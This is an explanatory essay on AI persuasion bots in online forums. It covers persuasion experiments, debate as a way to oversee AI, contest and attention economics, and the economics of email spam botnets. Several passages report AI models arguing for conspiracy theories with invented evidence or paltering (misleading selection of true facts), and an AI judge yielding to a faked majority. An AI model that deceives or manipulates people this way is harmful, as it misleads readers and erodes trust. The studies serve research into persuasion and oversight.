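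About 27 percent of the claims made by the AI without safeguards were false when it promoted a theory, compared with 12 percent when it argued against one. Participants still rated the promoting AI's arguments as stronger and said it gave them more information that was new to them. One reason may be that they had chosen theories they found somewhat plausible, so the promoting AI was agreeing with their judgment.

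One result suggested an advantage for the truth. Sixteen percent of the people who heard the case against their theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7 percent of those who heard the case for it. The AI promoting the theory convinced many people that it might be partly true, while the AI arguing against it persuaded a smaller number to mostly abandon it.

Well-known conspiracy theories should be easy for a bot to argue against, because it can draw on decades of published rebuttals. A bot answering a rumor that started this morning may have much less material to use.

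### Making the weapon asymmetric

Costello and colleagues then told the standard GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. When it promoted a theory, belief rose by 4.6 points, down from 11.9. When it argued against a theory, belief fell by 11.0 points, about as much as before.

Part of the change came from conversations in which the AI didn't follow its instructions. In about 15 percent of the conversations where it was told to promote the theory, it made no real attempt to, and it often argued against the theory after laying out the facts. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. When the AI did follow the instruction, it kept 64 percent of its earlier effect by choosing facts that misleadingly supported the theory and leaving out the context, a practice called *paltering*. Fact-checkers struggle with paltering because they can't mark any single sentence as false.

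If effects simply add up and both bots must be truthful, the one arguing for a false theory would have to reach 2.4 times as many people as its opponent to match its effect. The true side loses this advantage if only its own bot has to be truthful. A truthful bot that lowers belief in the theory by 11.0 points roughly offsets an unrestricted one that raises it by 11.9, and the side that wants to lie has no reason to accept the restriction.

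Some suppliers give true claims an advantage anyway. In a later experiment, Costello and colleagues gave four newer models permission to invent evidence about conspiracy theories. Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief by 23.2 points when arguing for a theory and lowered it by 17.1 when arguing against one. Grok 4 raised it by 20.9 and lowered it by 18.5, and Gemini 3 Pro raised it by 16.1 and lowered it by 25.3. GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote the theories or argued against them, so belief fell by 14.0 points even among people it was supposed to convince. If every supplier built models like GPT-5.2, persuasion bots would favor the truth on this kind of question, but a campaign could still use an open model. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* reports that a Llama model small enough for a laptop became at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o once a second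 model picked the most promising of at least 12 possible replies at each turn.

In the same experiment, the truth had a larger advantage in what people were willing to say publicly. Participants drafted a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation and said how likely they would be to share it. Among those who heard the case against the theory, the proportion who would share a post supporting it fell by 24 percentage points, and the proportion who would share one opposing it rose by 22. Claude and Grok, the two most effective promoters, increased supportive posts by less than 9 points, which could be due to chance. Costello and colleagues think people may be more careful about what they share because spreading a falsehood can hurt their reputation. They suggest this could give bots that argue against conspiracies an advantage over bots that promote them.

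That would help a forum, where people mostly see what others decide to post. But the posts in the experiment were only drafts. Also, a covert bot has no reputation to protect, so it will post what a persuaded human would be too embarrassed to share.

### More claims and more errors

Most political disagreements are less clear-cut than whether the moon landing was faked. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* covers 707 British political issues, with 19 models and 76,977 people. Policy positions usually aren't true or false, so the researchers checked the 466,769 claims that the models made to support them.

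The models persuaded best when told to provide a lot of facts and evidence. This moved people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the instruction was simply to be as persuasive as possible. It also made the models less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to provide facts, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. Training had a similar effect. The March 2025 version was 3.5 points more persuasive than the one from August 2024, but the share of its claims that were accurate was 12.5 percentage points lower. The researchers estimated that an AI with the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people 15.9 points and make about 22 checkable claims per conversation, 30 percent of them inaccurate. The average version they tested made about six, 16 percent of them inaccurate.

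The study found no sign, however, that lies are more persuasive than the truth. Telling a large Llama model to use made-up information didn't make it more persuasive, though this was a weak test because it raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Among conversations with the same number of claims, those with more inaccurate claims didn't persuade better either. The most likely explanation is that people are moved by the number of relevant claims, which also predicted persuasion in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, and that models make more mistakes when they produce a lot of them. A campaign that aims only to persuade could therefore spread falsehoods without intending to.

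In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) used questions with definite answers, mostly about physics and probability. An AI argued against each participant's answer to a question they were unsure about. It persuaded them 76 percent of the time when it was right and 82 percent of the time when it was wrong, a difference that could be due to chance. In a later experiment, participants were about 90 percent confident in their answers before the conversation, and advisers were more persuasive when they argued for the correct answer. That advantage was clear for human advisers but only borderline for the AI. Confident people may have better reasons to resist when they are right. If so, bots can most easily mislead people about subjects they know little about.

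The models themselves might be another source of asymmetry between true and false claims. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* found that models argued more persuasively for positions that matched the views they had expressed before the debate. If those views are usually accurate, models should be slightly worse at arguing for falsehoods. But that experiment used moral dilemmas and matters of opinion, and Claude Opus 4.6 showed no such weakness when arguing for conspiracy theories.

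### When someone hears both sides

In the experiments above, people mostly heard one advocate. A second advocate could point out the first one's errors, which might give the truth an advantage it lacks in a one-sided conversation.

AI safety researchers study whether true claims have an advantage because they want people to be able to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate, in which two equally capable AIs argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge. The proposal assumes that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. Researchers usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single AI argues for an answer that may be wrong and the judge asks it questions.

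In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that short debates didn't make judges more accurate. Debate did better in later experiments in which only the debaters could read the source text. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), human judges answered questions about stories they couldn't read. They were right 60 percent of the time without help and 88 percent of the time after a debate between AIs that had read the story. The debaters could quote from the story, and the judges could see which quotations were genuine.

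That last feature probably matters a great deal. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports that debate has worked best when the judge lacks decisive evidence that a debater can bring out, and that its lead over consultancy has been smaller in subjects like mathematics and logic. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that when people question a single AI adviser, many of their mistakes come from the adviser obscuring relevant evidence. An opponent has a strong incentive to bring that evidence up again.

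The gains are smaller for public controversies, where there is no hidden story to quote from. In the COVID-19 experiment from the previous section, Rahman and colleagues found that hearing two AIs raised people's accuracy from 63.2 to 70.1 percent. Among people with mainstream views, hearing one AI lowered accuracy from 63.4 to 55.9 percent.

The newest test is *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). It covered ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Participants picked one of two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and picked again. Each side had three turns of up to 100 words. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. When a single AI argued for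 one answer, accuracy showed no real change (51.3 to 48.8 percent).

Some of the gain from debate may come from the low starting point. Guessing between two statements would get half right, so a group that starts at 41 percent could improve just by becoming less sure of its mistakes. But another group in the study started at 52 percent and reached 63 percent after reading a debate. Although that gain wasn't statistically significant after correction for the number of tests, it makes the low starting point less likely to explain everything. Hearing two equally capable AIs seems to help people find the truth, but they still get about four in ten of these questions wrong.

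The group that reached 63 percent then discussed the question among themselves, and their accuracy was 62 percent afterward. Combining the judges' separate answers worked better. Carro and colleagues calculated that if groups had voted, with confident members counting for more, they would have been right 45.8 percent of the time before the debate and 65.3 percent after it.

AI judges benefited less reliably. With no instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 percent accuracy after reading debates, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 79.0 percent, a drop that may be due to chance. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discussed a debate, a copy that disagreed with the other two changed its answer 25 percent of the time, compared with 8 percent for copies in the majority. The outnumbered copy was, if anything, more likely to change its answer when it was right.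 People may not behave this way, but if they do, a bot operator could persuade more people by faking a majority than by making the better argument.

### How a forum thread compares

These results suggest that true claims have an advantage when equally good bots compete, provided readers can check the claims, hear both sides and have time to think. Forum threads vary a lot in how well they meet these conditions.

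Whether readers can check a claim depends mostly on the subject. If someone in a programming forum recommends a fix that doesn't work, another user can run the code and say so. Claims about what a politician intends or what a new drug will do in ten years can stay unresolved for the whole discussion.

This also affects whether people learn whom to trust. Jones and colleagues had an AI advise participants on four questions and then argue against a correct answer that the participants were very sure of. When participants had been told the right answer after each question, the AI persuaded them 67 percent of the time if its advice had always been right and 21 percent if it had always been wrong. When they hadn't been told, the figures were 38 and 48 percent, a difference that could be chance. On a subject where nobody finds out the answer, a forum account that has been wrong for months might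 therefore persuade people as well as an accurate one.

Threads show both sides better than private chats do, because replies appear under the post they answer and readers can often see a claim and its rebuttal together. But in the debate experiments, the two sides had equal space, and the researchers had them write at the same time because going second can be an advantage. No forum enforces conditions like these. One side may post forty comments and the other only two, and many readers will leave before they reach those two.

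Time is probably the scarcest of these. The researchers paid people to read both sides and give an answer, while someone scrolling through comments can stop whenever they like. Readers could ask an AI to check claims for them, but a small study suggests that relying on one may make them worse at checking claims themselves. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026) followed 67 people who judged whether news items were real. Talking to an AI improved their accuracy by 21 percent on the items they discussed, but after a month their accuracy on new items without its help was 15.3 percent lower than at the start. Readers would also need to know which AI to rely on, and without feedback they may have no good way to tell.

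Alexander's own conditions for a productive debate are stricter. Both people should want to be there, respect each other, have no audience cheering them on and stick to an agreed subject. A public thread always has an audience, and a covert bot can't be persuaded of anything. The two networks under the Filipino students' posts didn't even stick to an agreed subject, and a true claim has no advantage when the two sides are arguing about different claims.

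## What readers lose when both sides send more

Two campaigns can cancel each other out completely and still leave readers worse off, because readers have to read, skip or delete everything both sides send. The campaigns are in a *persuasion contest*, in which each side's success depends on its share of the total persuasion, not the amount, so a side that doubles its output gains nothing if its rival does the same.

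### Cheaper messages, same odds

Economists have a standard model of contests. Corchón, in *The theory of contests*, introduces it with two political parties whose chances of winning office equal their shares of the advertising. The same model works for bots. Suppose one side sends *m* messages, its rival sends *n*, each message costs *c*, and winning is worth *V*. The first side wins with probability *m*/(*m* + *n*), so its expected profit is

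*V* × *m*/(*m* + *n*) − *c* × *m*.

One more message raises a side's chance of winning by about *n*/(*m* + *n*)². The side keeps sending until that increase is worth only as much as the message costs, which happens when *V* × *n*/(*m* + *n*)² = *c*. If the two sides are equal, *n* = *m* and the condition becomes *V*/(4*m*) = *c*. So each side sends *V*/(4*c*) messages and spends *V*/4, whatever a message costs.

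Here is the result for a prize of $1 million, if a message takes three seconds to read.

| | $1 a message | 1 cent a message |
|---|---|---|
| Messages from each side | 250,000 | 25 million |
| Messages in all | 500,000 | 50 million |
| Spending by each side | $250,000 | $250,000 |
| Each side's chance of winning | 50% | 50% |
| Time to read every message once | about 417 hours | about 41,700 hours |

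The lower price saves the campaigns nothing, but reading time rises from about ten weeks of full-time work to about 21 years. At $20 an hour, that time is worth $833,000, more than the two campaigns spend combined. This is an *externality*, a cost that an activity imposes on people who take no part in it and are not compensated.

The campaigns lose too. Each has an even chance of winning $1 million and spends $250,000, so it expects a profit of $250,000. If neither spent anything and a coin toss picked the winner, each would expect $500,000. Corchón points out that equal contestants would all gain from a ban on the contest. Unequal ones might not agree to a ban. If winning is worth $3 million to one side and $1 million to the other, the first side expects about $1.69 million from the contest and only $1.5 million from the coin toss, so it would prefer the contest.

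The model assumes that the prize is fixed, but winning over a forum is worth less once people stop believing what they read there. Cheaper messages can also make small prizes worth competing for. If two neighbors in a planning dispute each have $100 at stake, the formula gives 25 messages each at $1 per message and 2,500 each at 1 cent.

The even odds come from assuming equal sides. In an unequal contest, the odds stay the same if messages become 99 percent cheaper for everyone, but they change if only one side gets the discount. A side that pays 1 cent a message wins two times in three against a rival that pays 2 cents and wants the prize equally. Waste also grows with the number of rivals, and ten equal sides would together spend $900,000 on the $1 million prize. Real spending may be even higher. *Evolutionary equilibrium in contests* discusses experiments in which laboratory contestants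 often spend more than the model predicts.

The most doubtful assumption is that an audience never becomes saturated, so that the 50 millionth message counts as much toward a side's share as the first. Ordinary diminishing returns wouldn't change the pattern much. If doubling a side's messages raised its influence by only 41 percent, each side would send half as many both before and after the price cut, so the cut would still multiply the total by 100. The growth would slow or stop if readers reached a point where further messages had almost no effect.

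### Attention

People who get more messages than they can handle stop reading most of them, so some of the loss comes from the ones they never read.

*Information Congestion* (Anderson and de Palma, 2008) treats a person's attention as common property, like a fishery open to every boat. A sender compares the cost of a message with its expected profit, which is the profit if the person reads it times the chance that they do. Each extra message lowers that chance for everyone else, but the sender has no reason to care. The paper calls this "over-fishing".

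Suppose someone gets 40 messages a day, 10 of them worth reading, and reads 20 at random. She finds five good ones. If senders add 360 worthless messages a day, she finds one good message every two days. She will probably also start reading fewer than 20, because people in this model keep reading only while the average message is worth the effort of opening one more. The senders have paid for messages nobody opens, and she has wasted time on some she didn't want. When she misses a message she would have valued, both she and its sender lose.

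Real readers don't choose messages at random, but Anderson and de Palma find that the same congestion appears when readers sort them first. In their example, a reader throws out the obvious junk, keeps the obviously important messages and puts the rest in a "Maybe" pile, which then becomes congested. Messages from a bot that writes like a person will usually get at least as far as that pile.

Persuasion bots make messages cheaper to send, which can help readers up to a point. If sending costs so much that people read everything they get and want more, a subsidy for senders makes everyone better off overall. Once there are more messages than people will read, a small tax on sending does more good, because the senders with the least to gain drop out first. *Information Overload in a Network of Targeted Communication* gives another reason to charge senders. Senders know what their messages contain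 and readers don't, so a charge makes the better-informed party decide which messages are worth sending.

Readers' limited attention may eventually cap the number of messages. In a later model from *Competition for attention in the Information (overload) Age* (Anderson and de Palma, 2012), total advertising reaches a ceiling as more industries compete for attention, although there is still too much of it.

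Their 2008 model counts senders' profits as a benefit to society. That makes sense for a shop telling people about a useful product, but in a persuasion contest one side's gain is the other's loss. Counting profits also affects their conclusion that too many people opt out of telemarketing calls, because they reason that people who opt out ignore the profits sellers lose. Society loses nothing when propaganda goes unread, but a reader who leaves a crowded forum also takes her attention away from honest writers, and she has little reason to consider their loss when deciding.

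### Trust

In 1970 the economist George Akerlof described how a market can collapse when buyers can't judge quality. Buyers who can't tell a good used car from a bad one will pay only what an average car is worth. Owners of good cars refuse to sell at that price, so the average car for sale gets worse, buyers offer less, and more owners withdraw.

Something similar can happen on a forum where readers can't tell honest posts from planted ones. Suppose 100 people would each write an honest post if everyone believed it. One won't post if trust falls below 100 percent, another if it falls below 99 percent, and so on. Readers trust every post equally, and their trust equals the share of posts that are honest.

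Now a campaign plants 50 posts. Two-thirds of the posts are honest (100 out of 150), so a third of the honest writers leave. That leaves 67 honest posts out of 117, or 57 percent, and about ten more writers leave. The process ends with 50 honest writers and 50 planted posts. If the campaign plants 100 posts instead, the number of honest writers falls from 100 to 50, then 33, then 25, and keeps falling until almost nobody is left.

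Fifty bots for a proposal and fifty against it might cancel out in the argument, but they would drive away as many honest writers as 100 bots on one side. A forum with stubborn members would keep more of them. If 20 of the 100 people would post no matter what, about 45 honest writers would remain among the 100 planted posts.

Honest writers may also leave because too few people read them. Anderson and de Palma show that the most profitable messages can crowd out the ones that readers would value more. Suppose any post costs 1 cent to write. A planted post earns 20 cents if someone reads it, while an honest writer gets satisfaction worth 10 cents. Campaigns keep adding posts until the chance of being read falls to 5 percent, where they break even. An honest post then brings its writer an average of half a cent of satisfaction for 1 cent of effort, so the honest writers quit. If the planted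 posts aren't worth reading, readers quit too. Anderson and de Palma call this the "lemons" problem of email, and note that spam led some people to close their accounts. On a forum with bots, the honest writers would probably leave sooner, because writing a post takes more effort than generating one with a bot.

Readers can turn to writers they already trust. *The impact of AI and digital platforms on the information ecosystem* (Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet, 2025) cites a field study in which Campante and colleagues found that concern about AI-generated misinformation lowered trust in news overall but raised demand for the most trusted outlets. That should help an established newspaper or a forum member with ten years of good answers, but it won't help a newcomer who has something true to say and no record.

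### Apparent consensus

People also learn from how many others agree. Suppose a reader starts with no idea whether a proposal would help the town. If it would, each resident has a 60 percent chance of supporting it, and if it wouldn't, a 40 percent chance. The reader sees ten comments, eight for and two against. Each supportive comment is 1.5 times as likely if the proposal would help, and each opposing comment offsets one supportive comment, leaving six. The ten comments together are therefore 1.5⁶, or about 11, times as likely if the proposal would help, so the reader should be about 92 percent sure that it would.

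If bots write four in five of the comments and divide evenly between the two sides, each comment is much weaker evidence. It then has a 52 percent chance of supporting a good proposal and a 48 percent chance of supporting a bad one. After the same eight-to-two split, the reader should be only about 62 percent sure. To be 92 percent sure again, the reader would need a lead of about 30 comments, and would have to read roughly 25 times as many comments to expect a lead that large.

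And that assumes the reader knows how many bots there are and that neither side has more. If either campaign might have posted 30 extra comments, which would cost 30 cents at the price above, a lead of 30 means very little. Residents who really agree can no longer show it by commenting. Polls and elections can still measure opinion, but nobody runs a poll on most of the things people discuss in forums.

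### Manipulation that fools nobody

Readers can learn to discount what they see, but campaigns may have to keep manipulating them anyway. The economist Bengt Holmström showed why with a model of employment. An employer judges a worker's ability from output, which also depends on effort and luck, so the worker puts in extra effort to look more able. The employer expects this and allows for it, so nobody is fooled. But a worker who stopped would seem less able than he really is, because the employer would still make the same allowance. Economists call this *signal jamming*.

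Suppose a town's restaurants all deserve 3.5 stars, and each buys enough fake reviews to add half a star. Diners know this and treat a 4 as a 3.5. An owner who refuses to buy fakes gets 3.5 stars, which diners treat as a 3, so he has to buy them to get the reputation he deserves.

*Strategic Manipulation of Internet Opinion Forums*, a 2006 paper by Dellarocas, applies this reasoning to companies that secretly praise their own products online. In a wide range of markets, provided honest reviews are accurate enough, both society and every company would be better off if nobody could manipulate the forum. But companies are stuck in a "rat race", because consumers would be biased against any company that stopped. Filters that make manipulation more expensive reduce the waste.

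Fake reviews can sometimes make ratings more informative. *Oligopoly Competition in Fake Reviews* (Yasui and Yoshimoto, 2025) models rival companies that know the quality of their own products. Each rating is the sum of true quality, fake reviews and random noise. A company with a better product buys more fakes because it expects to sell more at a higher price, and so gains more from a better rating. If fakes add 0.2 stars to a 3-star product and 0.7 to a 4-star product, the gap between them grows from 1 star to 1.5. The noise stays the same, so consumers who understand how companies use fakes can tell the two products apart more easily. On average, these consumers are better off than they would be without fake reviews.

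Naive consumers, who believe the ratings, do much worse. They overpay for overrated products, and stronger competition can increase the number of fake ratings. The benefit to sophisticated consumers also depends on which companies manipulate most. Dellarocas found that a forum becomes less informative if worse companies manipulate more, and *Manipulation Through Biased Product Reviews* (Aköz, Arbatli and Celik, 2020) likewise finds that consumers benefit when the better company puts more effort into manipulation.

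That condition seems unlikely to hold in politics. How much a side spends on bots depends on its money and what it stands to gain, and the side with the better case doesn't always have more of either. Readers also need to know how much manipulation to expect, which is difficult when the price of a message is falling fast. If they discount ratings by half a star when campaigns are adding a whole one, they get fooled, and if they discount too much, they stop believing honest people.

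### Models of AI and information quality

Some economists have recently modeled how AI affects the information people get. Their models mostly concern publishers, websites and platforms rather than two rival campaigns, but they help show when text that is cheap to produce should leave readers worse off.

Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet assume that publishers earn money from visits and choose how much truth and how many lies to produce. Some readers recognize lies and ignore them. The others can't tell the difference, so publishers can attract them with either. If both groups value new information equally, publishers produce only the truth when two numbers add up to more than 1: the fraction of readers who can spot lies, and the cost of producing a lie divided by the cost of producing the truth.

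For example, suppose 60 percent of readers can spot lies. If a lie costs half as much as the truth, 0.6 and 0.5 add up to 1.1, and nobody publishes lies. If a lie costs only 30 percent as much, the total is 0.9, and 59 percent of new information is false. (The exact percentage depends on how quickly readers lose interest as more information appears; this one uses the value from Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet's illustrations.) A fairly small drop in the relative cost of lying can therefore cause a large increase in false information.

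Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet are fairly confident that AI lowers the cost of producing lies relative to the truth. They are less sure how it affects readers' ability to spot lies, because AI can help both the people who write them and the people who check them. They call this the "drone war effect" and presume that AI helps the liars more. The debate experiments in the previous section give some reason to be more hopeful, since people who heard two AIs argue gave more correct answers. The model also leaves out reputation, so publishers in it don't lose future readers by lying. That is hard to reconcile with the evidence that worried readers turn to trusted outlets.

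In this model, AI can reduce the supply of true information even if nobody lies. If people get their news from AI summaries, publishers get fewer visits and have less reason to investigate. In the worst case, they stop producing new information, and the AI has nothing new to summarize.

Zhang and Zhang (2025), in *The Economics of Information Pollution in the Age of AI*, are more pessimistic. They assume that AI can replace people in writing low-quality content but can only assist them in writing high-quality content, so cheaper AI mostly makes bad content cheaper. For example, if AI accounts for 80 percent of the cost of a junk article and 10 percent of the cost of a careful one, halving the price of AI cuts the cost of the junk article by 40 percent and the careful one by 5 percent. In their model, bad content increases and society ends up worse off. They also treat trust as a stock that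 information pollution uses up, so a long period of heavy pollution can leave people stuck at a low level of trust.

Their conclusion depends on AI being unable to do careful work by itself, which looks less plausible as AI improves. DiResta's bot, for instance, already writes fact-checks. If AI reduced the effort of investigating and checking claims as much as it reduces the effort of making them up, this reason to expect more pollution would no longer hold. Readers would still have more messages to deal with.

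*Generative AI, Information Supply and Quality Online* (Krasowski, 2026) reaches a more optimistic result. In its model, people choose between websites and a chatbot that combines the websites' content. The chatbot takes visitors away from the sites, but AI also makes new sites cheaper to create. The formulas imply that the number of sites grows if the percentage cut in creation costs is larger than the percentage of users who switch to the chatbot. If a third of users switch and costs fall by only a fifth, the number of sites falls by about 17 percent.

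As AI improves, the quality of what people read falls at first and then rises. A weak chatbot takes visitors from good sites without offering much in return, and cheaper content production mainly adds worse sites. A strong enough chatbot combines the available information so well that people end up better informed than before AI. So the decline in activity that researchers have measured on Wikipedia and on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, could be temporary.

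This depends on the sites being worth combining. Krasowski assumes that every source the chatbot can read improves it, whatever the source's quality, and acknowledges that this may be unrealistic. The model also includes no one who posts to deceive. A chatbot that trusts planted posts, like those of the peptide sellers in r/biohackers, could get worse as it reads more sources.

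## How email spam made money and what cut its profits

A spammer makes a profit if the average message earns more than it costs to send. What a message earns depends on the share of messages that mail systems deliver (*d*), the share of delivered messages that lead to a sale (*r*) and the sender's margin on each sale (*m*). If a message costs *c* to send, the campaign is profitable when

*d* × *r* × *m* > *c*.

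Multiplying *d* by *r* gives the *conversion rate*, the share of messages sent that produce the result the sender wants. The *break-even rate*, *c*/*m*, is the conversion rate at which revenue equals the cost of sending. If sending a million messages costs $100 and each sale brings in $50, the sender breaks even at two sales per million messages.

Filters reduce *d*, shutting down the spammers' machines raises *c*, and cutting off card payments reduces *m*. The further spammers were above the break-even rate, the more of this they could survive, but no researcher had published a careful measurement of that margin before 2008.

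### A campaign measured from inside

In *Spamalytics*, Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008) measured the conversion rate of spam without adding any spam of their own. They studied Storm, a *botnet*, or network of malware-infected computers under one operator's control. Most of Storm's machines sent spam. Other infected machines relayed message templates and address lists to them from a few master servers.

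The researchers ran eight infected machines of their own as relays and changed the instructions that passed through them. The spam still went to the same people, but its links now led to the researchers' copy of Storm's pharmacy site. Visitors could fill a shopping cart, but clicking "Checkout" led to an error page. The researchers counted each such click as a sale and never collected anyone's name or card number. They excluded visits by automated programs from their counts, such as those security companies use to inspect links in spam.

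They followed the pharmacy campaign for 26 days in March and April 2008.

| Stage | Number | Share of messages sent |
|---|---|---|
| Messages sent | 347,590,389 | 100% |
| Accepted by mail servers (estimate) | 82.7 million | 23.8% |
| Visits to the site | 10,522 | 0.003% |
| Attempted purchases | 28 | 0.000008% |

That is one attempted purchase for every 12.4 million messages sent, or every 3 million that a mail server accepted. About one visit in 376 led to an attempt to buy.

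An email provider may put a message in a spam folder even after its mail server accepts it. Kanich and colleagues couldn't measure how often this happened for every recipient, but they added test accounts to the address lists. Gmail let about one pharmacy message in 15,000 into the inbox, and Hotmail let in none. If every provider had filtered as well as Gmail, only about 24,000 messages would have reached inboxes, and 44 percent of them would have had to produce a visit to match the number recorded. Most of the visitors almost certainly used mail services with much weaker filters.

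The 28 shopping carts were worth $2,731.88, nearly all of it for "male-enhancement" products. That comes to $7.86 per million messages sent. Hiring someone to send a million messages then cost a little under $80, about ten times as much. The gap was wider for most spammers, because they usually advertised other people's shops for a commission. If the shop kept half, the spammer earned $3.93 per million messages, so hired sending would have had to be 20 times cheaper to pay off.

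Storm's operators kept sending pharmacy spam anyway. Kanich and colleagues inferred that the operators were running the campaign themselves and so didn't pay the retail price. The pharmacy messages went to much the same mix of addresses as the messages that spread Storm's malware, which only the botnet's owners had a reason to send. Both campaigns also used addresses that Storm had copied from infected computers, while the smaller campaigns on the botnet did not.

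The researchers' relays handled roughly 1.5 percent of the network, so they estimated that running the whole campaign continuously would bring in about $3.5 million a year. The shop would take half, leaving $1.75 million. They guessed that the main expense was the equivalent of two or three good programmers. This would be a decent business, but the profit per message would be so small that new defenses could hurt it.

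All of this is based on 28 attempted purchases. The same campaign could typically have produced about 19 to 40 by chance alone. Some payments might have failed, while repeat orders would have added revenue. Kanich and colleagues warned other researchers not to assume that the same rate applies to other campaigns.

Their own data show why. Storm also sent malware messages, disguised as electronic postcards, to get people to download a free program. In one campaign, one message in 265,000 led someone to run the program, about 47 times the rate at which the pharmacy messages led to a purchase attempt. Rates had probably also fallen over time. Kanich and colleagues cite a 2003 newspaper investigation in which one spammer made a sale for about every 2,800 messages advertising a herbal stimulant. That is more than 4,000 times Storm's pharmacy rate, though it is only one anecdote about a different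 product.

### Why such a low rate could pay

The next table compares break-even rates for different kinds of advertising, assuming each sale earns the advertiser $50. The direct mail and spam prices come from Kanich and colleagues. The display price of $2 per thousand views is an assumption.

| Medium | Cost per million messages | Sales per million needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| Direct mail | $250,000 to $1 million | 5,000 to 20,000 |
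| Online display ads | $2,000 | 40 |
| Spam through a hired botnet | $80 | 1.6 |

Storm's pharmacy campaign made 0.08 sales per million emails, so on these assumptions it could break even only if sending cost less than about $4 per million. Even at 25 cents a letter, a direct mail company with the same conversion rate would spend about $3 million on letters for every sale. Direct mail companies therefore try to avoid writing to people who won't buy, while a spammer would save almost nothing by doing so.

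Some botnet owners made their money by charging other spammers. *Spams meet Cryptocurrencies* (2019) cites an investigation by Stone-Gross and colleagues into another botnet, Cutwail, whose operators made an estimated $1.7 million to $4.2 million in profit in about a year. Customers paid $100 to $500 per million messages. A customer earning $50 per sale would have needed two to ten sales per million messages to break even, or about 25 to 125 times Storm's rate. Either the customers' campaigns worked much better than Storm's, or many of the customers were losing money.

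### What spam cost everyone else

Rao and Reiley (2012), in *The Economics of Spam*, estimated that spam cost American companies and consumers almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million worldwide. Other people lost about $100 for every dollar they took in. An earlier draft, Reiley and Rao's *The Economics of Spam* (2012), estimated that spam did at least 100 times as much damage as car pollution and three times as much as car theft, relative to what the people responsible gained.

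The largest part of the cost is people's time, and that estimate depends heavily on a guess about how many seconds each message takes. In Digitopoly's *Is SPAM a public policy problem?* (2012), the economist Joshua Gans explains that Rao and Reiley allowed five seconds for each spam message that got past the filters, which came to $14 billion a year at $25 an hour. Gans asked around and concluded that one second was more realistic, which would reduce the figure to $2.8 billion. Most of the rest was $6.5 billion for anti-spam technology, which Gans also considered a rough guess. With his figure for time, the total is $9.3 billion and the ratio falls to about 46 to 1.

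The estimate also leaves out any benefit to buyers. Chiao and MacKie-Mason (2012) argue that some people evidently want spam, since they respond to it. If buyers valued their purchases at $200 million more than they paid, counting that benefit would halve the ratio again, to about 23 to 1. Other choices in the estimate make spam look less harmful than it was. It counts only American costs but worldwide revenue, and it uses revenue rather than profit, which would be smaller. The figure of 100 is therefore very uncertain, but the errors would have to be much larger than these to bring the harm down to the size of the revenue.

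Gans suggested that if keeping email working takes $8 billion to $20 billion a year, that is the price of letting strangers write to each other, and he wondered whether it was worth paying. People could avoid much of the expense by accepting messages only from those they already know, but they would lose the messages they want from strangers.

If the whole industry took in only $200 million, defenders might be able to make spam unprofitable instead of filtering it forever.

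### Shutting down the senders

On November 11, 2008, two internet providers disconnected McColo, a hosting company in California, after a *Washington Post* investigation into its customers. McColo hosted the servers that controlled six major botnets. The infected computers in those botnets kept running but no longer received instructions.

Spam fell immediately. Google's *2008: The year in spam* (2009) put the drop at 70 percent, while Spamhaus, which publishes blocklists of addresses that send spam, saw a drop of about 60 percent. Other reports ranged from 5 to 90 percent. Spamhaus thought the low figures probably came from companies that counted only the spam left after blocklists had rejected most of it.

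Email users probably noticed less improvement than the totals suggest. Clayton (2009), in *How much did shutting down McColo help?*, examined mail arriving at a British internet provider with about 150,000 customers. Much of the spam that disappeared was spam the provider could already block easily. For example, some customers had their mail set to reject messages to addresses that didn't exist, and these rejections fell from as many as 900,000 a day to about 50,000.

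The botnets' operators only needed new control servers to resume sending spam. When McColo got its connection back for a few hours, the infected machines started sending again. By the second half of March 2009, about four months after the shutdown, Google found that spam had returned to its earlier volume. *Google: Spam Keeps on Trucking* (Hines, 2009) quotes a Google employee who thought spammers were reorganizing so that another shutdown like McColo's couldn't stop them. Later shutdowns had briefer effects. According to Google's *Q1'10 spam & virus trends from Postini* (2010), spam recovered in less than a month after a provider called 3FN went offline in 2009, and in two days after another provider, Real Host, did.

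Defenders then targeted whole botnets. The largest was Rustock, which had infected over a million computers and could send 30 billion messages a day, according to Rao and Reiley, quoted in Conversable Economist's *The Economics of Spam* (2012). Microsoft, the drug company Pfizer and security researchers located its control servers, and courts in the United States and the Netherlands let them seize those servers in March 2011.

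Silicon UK reports that spam fell from about 52 billion messages a day to 33 billion within a week. But the total for March was only about 2 percent lower, partly because other botnets sent more and partly because the total included about two weeks before the seizure. eWeek's *Rustock Botnet Size Nearly Halved Since Server Takedown* reports that the number of computers infected with Rustock's malware had fallen from 1.6 million to just over 700,000 by June.

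Shutting down a botnet cost its operator money until the operator rebuilt it. The remaining botnets could still earn as much per delivered message as before, so they had a strong incentive to take over the lost business.

### Closing the merchants' accounts

In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues looked for a part of the spam business that would be harder to replace than a server. They collected nearly a billion links from three months of spam in 2010, traced the sites behind them and bought goods from a sample of them. By then most spammers were advertisers who earned a commission of 30 to 50 percent. An *affiliate program* ran the shops they advertised, took the payments and arranged delivery.

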